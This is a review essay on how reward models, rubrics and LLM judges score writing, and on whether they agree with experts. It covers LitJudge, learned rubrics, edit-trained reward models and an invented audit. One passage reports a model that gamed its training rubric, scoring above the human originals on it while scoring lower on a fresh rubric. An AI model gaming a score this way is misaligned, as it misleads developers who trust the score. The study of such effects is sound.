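Preference scores are only one possible source of machine clichés. Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, examined these stages separately in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage, a model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They then used an untuned model from the other family to measure how unlikely each word or word fragment was, given the text before it.

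For Zephyr, surprise fell by 24.9% after supervised fine-tuning and was still 24.0% below its starting level after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. The prose therefore became more predictable to an outside reader before the models learned from any preferences. Preference training then made the stories more predictable to each family's own final model. It seems to have strengthened a house style without making the prose more predictable in general.

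Earlier work suggests the opposite. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity while preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA got answers that all meant the same thing, but TruthfulQA asks factual questions, where answers should agree. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, so replacing the reward model might not remove the story.

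Human raters probably contribute as well. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues that annotators favour answers to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly accurate reward model would learn that preference, and more data from the same kind of annotators wouldn't remove it.

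Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training makes a model favor predictable prose when it acts as a judge. Such a preference could create a loop, in which training makes a model's prose more predictable and its verdicts then train the next model to be more predictable still. When they asked which of two stories was better, training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, though the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the most different pairs. The wording of the question was a more immediate danger. When the researchers asked which text was "more creative", one trained judge chose a scrambled version over the original story 87% of the time.

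### What recent models train on

Some developers have moved from preference reward models to rubrics for open-ended work, with a model judge checking each answer against written criteria. Baldo and colleagues cite the reports on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 as examples. Image generators such as SD3.5M-PickScore still use preference scorers directly.

The low ranks that HPSv3 gives to paintings therefore may not affect every new model. A rubric can also overlook good qualities, because it rewards only what its writers thought to include. If it rewards vivid imagery and a clear emotional arc, a flat and deliberately unresolved story will lose marks however good it is. Whether a particular lab's rubrics penalise expert work depends on their wording and on the judge that applies them, which are both separate from a public leaderboard.

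### Has the score captured the field?

Besides changing what models produce, scores may change what people want. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how a person or group with rich or still-forming values encounters a simplified version of those values, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up skipping the opera because it involves too little walking.

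Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Drawing on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, Nguyen recounts how schools once pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities. After the rankings appeared, schools whose missions fell outside the formula dropped in rank and lost donations and applicants, and most schools gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen distinguishes the many students who came to care about the ranking itself, a clear case of value capture, from the administrators, who may have kept their values but had to respond to incentives.

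Guo and colleagues call reducing aesthetics to one reward score a classic case of value capture. But an image generator has no richer values for the score to replace, so the claim must be about the people who build or use it.

Some developers clearly still use their own judgement alongside scores. Ma and colleagues abandoned the LAION predictor because they distrusted its high scores for oil paintings, and Baldo and colleagues treated it as a warning when the reward rose while a benchmark fell. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, in which people keep checking a simple measure against what they care about. But Magid and colleagues observe that designers of image generators use reward scores for evaluation, assuming that a higher score means a better model. If developers say their goal is good pictures but decide only by the score, that would be what Nguyen calls application capture.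 Showing that this happens would take evidence about developers' decisions, such as how often a company releases the higher-scoring model after artists preferred the other one in a blind test.

A leaderboard can change a field's direction without changing what anyone values. If customers and investors follow it, developers have a reason to climb it whatever they think of it, much as the law schools did. The training experiments show what happens to models when developers optimise a score, but not how much public rankings influence which scores developers choose.

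Guo and colleagues propose that users' taste adapts to the models, which they call "reversed alignment". In a private loop, someone asks for blur or grief, gets a glossy picture, and gradually learns to ask for gloss. In a public loop, glossy pictures fill people's feeds and become the norm, and the next round of preference data reflects the new taste. HPSv3 learned largely from comparisons of generated pictures, including choices by Midjourney users, so part of the public loop exists. The change in taste is conjecture. Researchers could test it by assigning people to use either DanceFlux or a more faithful generator for several months and having them rate the same unfamiliar paintings before and after.

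*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below conventional academic paintings, and that training on present taste suppresses the kind of work from which new movements grow. It concedes that some artistic revolutions, such as the Renaissance, were largely welcome from the start. The *Olympia* example is a thought experiment, and it considers only an unpopular picture that later became famous. Most unpopular pictures started no movement, so unpopularity is a poor guide to which work will matter later. The argument better supports keeping unpopular styles available to artists who ask for them, as Nano Banana does, than rewarding unpopularity.

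## Building scores that agree with experts

The cheapest way to bring a model judge closer to experts is to put their past decisions in its prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B, the judge that had ranked human literature reviews near the bottom. They call the result LitJudge. Before it compares two drafts, it gets up to three examples of each of these kinds:

- Past comparisons of drafts with a similar structure. Software reduces each draft to its headings and lead sentences, maps how the paragraphs relate, and looks for the closest match.
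- Past comparisons on similar topics, as a guide to how much coverage and citation experts expect.
- Research gaps taken from expert-written drafts, as examples of good suggestions.

When the judge was given the past comparisons, which include the experts' verdicts, its rank correlation with experts on overall utility rose from 0.467 to 0.792. The largest gain was on research gaps, from 0.430 to 0.842, and the smallest on coverage, from 0.552 to 0.576. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised the correlation on overall utility to 0.634, so about half the gain there came from having any examples at all.

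LitJudge's measured agreement with experts may be too high, because Zhao and colleagues used the same 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation and state no split between the two. An example on the same topic could therefore contain one of the drafts being judged, along with the experts' opinion of it. This is a particular worry for research gaps, where the gain was largest. If a research gap came from the human draft under comparison, the judge could recognise that draft by its own suggestions. Zhao and colleagues report robust transfer to held-out AI subfields (20% of the total), but they give no correlation for it in the paper's text. In a small biology pilot, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.88.

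A correlation of 0.792 still leaves room for the original reversal, but results with stronger models are more reassuring. LitJudge reached 0.976 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For ten competitors without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 165

A correlation of 0.976 corresponds to a sum of 4. The only way to get that sum is to swap two pairs of neighbours, so the human drafts must have come first or second.

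### Rewriting the rubric until experts win

LitJudge needs expert votes, which are expensive. Li and colleagues found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that model judges preferred machine-written sections of research papers. To avoid relying on expert votes, they assumed that a good human original is better than a model's version and searched for criteria that would score the original higher. Ordinary model-written rubrics didn't help because the machine version scored higher on them every time.

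Their method revises the instructions a model follows to write a rubric. For each paper with a section removed, the model writes four to six weighted criteria. A judge then scores the original section and a machine version against them. A third model, the optimiser, receives the average scores and a summary of the individual cases, starting with those where the human text did worst. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap in the human text's favour, and the cycle repeats.

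Li and colleagues ran seven rounds on sections from eight papers and checked the results on five others. On those five, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the machine sections. Three-quarters of the change in the gap between them came from lower scores for the machine text.

The early rubrics were checklists of a paper's claims, methods and results. A model could score well by summarizing the whole paper in every section, while the human author lost marks for leaving things out. The learned rubrics give the most weight, 35% to 40%, to staying within the section's purpose. They also reward selection, economy and leaving out details that belong elsewhere.

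Much of that advice is sound, but some of it goes too far. The learned instructions forbid exact numerical results in an abstract, and they cap the scope score at 5 out of 10 if the abstract includes even one minor detail that belongs in another section. Zhao and colleagues' abstract would lose marks for giving a win rate and two correlations, though many researchers would call those numbers its most useful part.

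### Quality or machine style?

A rubric trained to separate human text from machine text might only detect the marks of machine writing. The optimiser was told to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but an instruction can't guarantee that it did. Li and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6's sections with human papers of different quality. The human lead was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones. There is no obvious reason why a rubric that only detected machine style would produce this pattern, so it's decent evidence that the rubrics measure some aspect of quality.

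The evidence is partly circular, though. Li and colleagues used Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to rate the papers' writing quality, and chose the 13 papers for developing the rubrics from those it rated highest. The same model wrote the competing sections, generated the rubrics and judged the results. The "expert" standard therefore partly reflects one model's ratings of academic prose. The other two experiments have a stronger standard because they used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners and Wikipedia articles that human editors had marked as good.

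Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the learned rubrics. The scale in the table sets the human original at 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

For papers, they made three successive rubrics, trained the model on two of them, and reported the lowest of the three scores. This precaution mattered because a rubric can evidently be gamed even when it comes from expert text. After training on the first rubric alone, the model scored 11.0 on it, above the human originals, while its score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0.

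In blind comparisons, Li and colleagues preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2 on their own papers, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These results are very unlikely to be luck. But the judges had designed the method and knew which habits it was meant to remove, so they may have recognised which text was which. They also compared the trained model only with the original, and nobody tested blind whether its sections come close to the human ones, as the score of 9.6 implies.

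Training also made the story model write longer sentences and use more semicolons, which its rubric didn't penalise. Its sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the novels and 13 before training. It used 1.4 semicolons per 100 words, while the prize-winning novelists used 0.9 and the untrained model 0.15. Li and colleagues largely fixed this by multiplying the rubric score by a second score, which simple code calculated from 12 features such as sentence length. The average sentence fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

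### Learning from an editor's changes

Professional writers' edits offer another source of expert judgement. When a writer edits a machine draft, the edited version is presumably better, and both versions are about the same thing. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, built reward models on this idea. They used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, 1,000 of them for training. MFA-trained writers had made about eight edits to each paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after. The best model learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the two scores.

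To test it, they assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark, a set of 4,729 pairs of texts from five older collections. Experts judged the pairs in four of the collections, and visitors to Chatbot Arena judged those in the fifth. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with these judgments. Pangram, an AI detector, serves as a control because it does not measure writing quality.

| Collection | Edit-trained model | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
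|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against machine text | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Long texts, mixed sources | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| Edited and unedited paragraphs | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Human against human text | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Arena votes | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% | 40.9% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe most existing models as barely better than chance, but GPT-4o's 7.5% accuracy is far below chance and shows a strong preference for machine text. In the first collection, the right answer is evidently always the human text, since Pangram, which detects AI-generated text, got every pair right. A scorer can therefore get a perfect score there just by identifying which text a human wrote. Without that collection, the edit-trained model averages 67.9%, o3 63.5% and Pangram 56.2%, so the edit-trained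 model's lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four.

The edit-trained model is clearly best on edited paragraphs, the kind of work it was trained on. o3 did just as well on pairs of human texts, one by an award-winning author and the other a trained writer's imitation. The edit-trained model predicted Arena votes no better than chance. That isn't necessarily a fault in a score meant to follow experts, though crowd votes are also noisy.

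The best evidence that the reward model measures more than whether a human or a machine wrote a text comes from comparisons in which every text was machine-written. Nine professional writers each ranked some of 100 sets containing a first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the revision, out of 20, that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs. Agreement was higher when the gap between the model's scores was larger, rising from 55% for an individual writer when the scores differed by less than half a point to 80% when they differed by more than three points.

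Edits of machine drafts teach a scorer which machine habits to remove, but they contain no examples of excellent human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore added 180 human paragraphs, assigning a 10 to those by famous authors and a 7.5 to those by published MFA students. The retrained model then gave original passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Passages that language models wrote from short summaries of the originals got medians of 4.8 to 6.6. This is poor evidence that the award-winning authors write better, because the model had just been trained to give such authors a 10.

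### What later scorers have managed

Later results differ on which design works best. The best reward model in *Beyond Correctness*, which writes out its reasoning, far outperformed ordinary ones. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow differing preferences, found the opposite on writing. There, a generative reward model, which writes out its verdict, reached 62.4%, while an ordinary scoring model reached 67.7%. *RMGAP* suggests that long answers, which vary in format and phrasing, may distract the generative models.

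A possible weakness of written reasoning is that a judge choosing between two texts will often be right for a bad reason, and ordinary training rewards it anyway. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 12,000 human critiques to teach a second model which points a good critique should make. During training, a judge that picks the right text earns extra credit according to this score:

critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

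Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The method beat its competitors on all seven benchmarks. The two writing benchmarks were the Arena part of the Writing Quality Benchmark and LitBench, whose labels Fein and colleagues took from Reddit votes. For writing, the method therefore predicts the public's preferences better, but whether it also predicts experts' preferences better is still open.

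*Writer-R1* (2026), which also trains writing models with changing rubrics, had four experts score the results without knowing which model wrote them. The experts confirmed the improvement over both starting models. But they applied the same criteria as the model judges, so they had no way to object to the criteria themselves.

### How much of taste fits in a rubric

Rubrics can only help with preferences that someone can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much rubrics leave out. They collected real decisions about 2.8 million texts, including upvotes, paper acceptances and prizes. For each kind of decision, they searched for the best set of written criteria and compared its predictions with those of a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes.

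Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a scorer rates a chosen text above one that wasn't chosen, where 0.5 is guessing. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. The criteria's improvement over guessing was therefore 57% of the trained model's (0.165 versus 0.292). Better criteria, stronger judges and corrections for irrelevant clues didn't close the gap.

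Expert choices were easier to put into words than popular ones. The criteria predicted editors' best-of lists of creative writing as well as the trained model did. For research papers, they captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a rubric to follow experts, although the differences for research papers are small.

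When two annotators looked at texts that scored high with the trained model but not on the stated criteria, they often found clear writing, a twist or something new. Spangher and colleagues also found that the more a preference model emphasised stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost. Training on a rubric may therefore produce prose that meets every criterion but has less of what the experts liked and couldn't explain.

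### Keeping disagreement in the score

No single score can match experts and general readers when they prefer different work. A leaderboard can instead give each work one strength per group of readers:

P(i beats j in group g) = σ(β(i,g) − β(j,g))

This method fits the Bradley–Terry model separately to each group's votes, and its main drawback is lower precision. The margin of error on an even split is about 3 percentage points with 950 general readers and about 14 with 50 editors.

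Readers can be grouped without defining the groups in advance. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a small model for each reader to predict their choices from measurable features of the texts, then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most. The sorting used no information about the readers' training. General readers fell mostly into one group, while a set that included literature students was spread across both. But the readers came from different datasets, so the groups may partly reflect the texts they were given.

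Scoring writing by one person's taste requires many choices from that person. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues) recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of interactive stories and kept each player's choices separate. The average of only 5.4 choices per player is enough to study broad patterns but too few to learn most people's taste. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is a preference dataset built specifically for personalising creative writing. Personal scores make sense for a writing assistant, but they can't establish whether a model writes as well as professionals, because that comparison needs a shared standard.

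### Whose style becomes the standard

Calibrating a score to experts can entrench their current habits. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. Matching drafts by structure may favour familiar ways of organising a review, and the sample research gaps may over-represent fashionable directions. If many people used such a judge uncritically, it could discourage unusual but valuable reviews.

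This worry predates language models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) cites the critic John Aldridge's charge that MFA programmes produce "clonal fabrications of writers", and one writer interviewed for it said that "we are already trained to think algorithmically" about books. The edit-based reward models learned from people with this training. Li and colleagues derived their story rubrics from old, out-of-copyright novels, which may explain the semicolons.

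Zhao and colleagues reply that LitJudge deliberately picks research gaps that differ from one another, that new topics and experts can refresh its examples, and that LitJudge should help with development and triage without replacing human review. The last point is the most convincing. Choosing varied examples covers more of what experts have already suggested, but it can't supply a direction that none of them has thought of, and Zhao and colleagues don't test whether it protects unconventional drafts.

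A better reply is that leaving a judge uncalibrated also entrenches a style. Qwen's uncalibrated verdicts overwhelmingly favoured GPT-5.2's reviews, and no field had chosen that standard. Expert calibration at least makes the standard visible, so people can argue about who is on the panel. Keeping the experts' split votes would also help. If two of five experts prefer an unusual draft, training the score towards 40% preserves their view, which would be lost by training on the majority verdict.

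### An audit in numbers

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model judge undervalues human essays. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps would work for most preference scores.

The developer commissions 200 short essays from experienced essayists as human anchors and has a current model write a competing essay for each, with the same brief, length and plain formatting. Five experts who wrote none of the essays vote on every pair without knowing the source. Nine general readers do the same, and the developer stores their votes separately. The developer runs the judge on each pair in both orders. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three texts, so 1,000 expert votes on pairs of similar length might cost up to $10,000.

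Before anyone votes, the developer writes down what will count as a reversal. The 95% interval for how often the experts prefer the human essays must lie entirely above 50%, the judge's must lie entirely below 50%, and the experts must agree with each other more often than they would by chance.

By majority vote, the experts prefer the human essay in 136 of the 200 pairs, or 68% (interval 62% to 74%). Two experts agree on a pair 71% of the time, compared with 54% if their votes were independent and in the same proportions. The judge picks the human essay in 60 pairs, or 30% (24% to 36%), so the result is a reversal. If the experts had preferred the human essay in only 52% of pairs, the developer couldn't have called it a reversal, however low the judge's figure. General readers prefer the human essay in 45% of pairs (38% to 52%). The judge picks it less often than either group, so popular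 taste can't fully explain the judge's choices.

The developer then tries two fixes, using examples from other briefs, and adds an AI detector as a control. The detector always picks the human essay. Like BLIP for paintings, it shows how well a scorer can do without any preference for quality.

| Scorer | Agrees with an individual expert | Correct where experts prefer the human essay | Correct where experts prefer the machine essay |
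|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 47% | 45 of 136 | 49 of 64 |
| AI detector | 64% | 136 of 136 | 0 of 64 |
| Repair A | 66% | 130 of 136 | 14 of 64 |
| Repair B | 69% | 116 of 136 | 40 of 64 |
| Another expert | 71% | – | – |

Repair A fixes the low rank and agrees with experts far more often than the original judge did. But it barely beats the detector, and it almost never picks the machine essay when the experts preferred it. It has mostly replaced a preference for machine text with a preference for human text. Repair B agrees with an expert almost as often as another expert does, and it is usually right on both kinds of pair. If the developer keeps adjusting Repair B against these 200 pairs, they will no longer be a fair test, and the next audit will need new essays.
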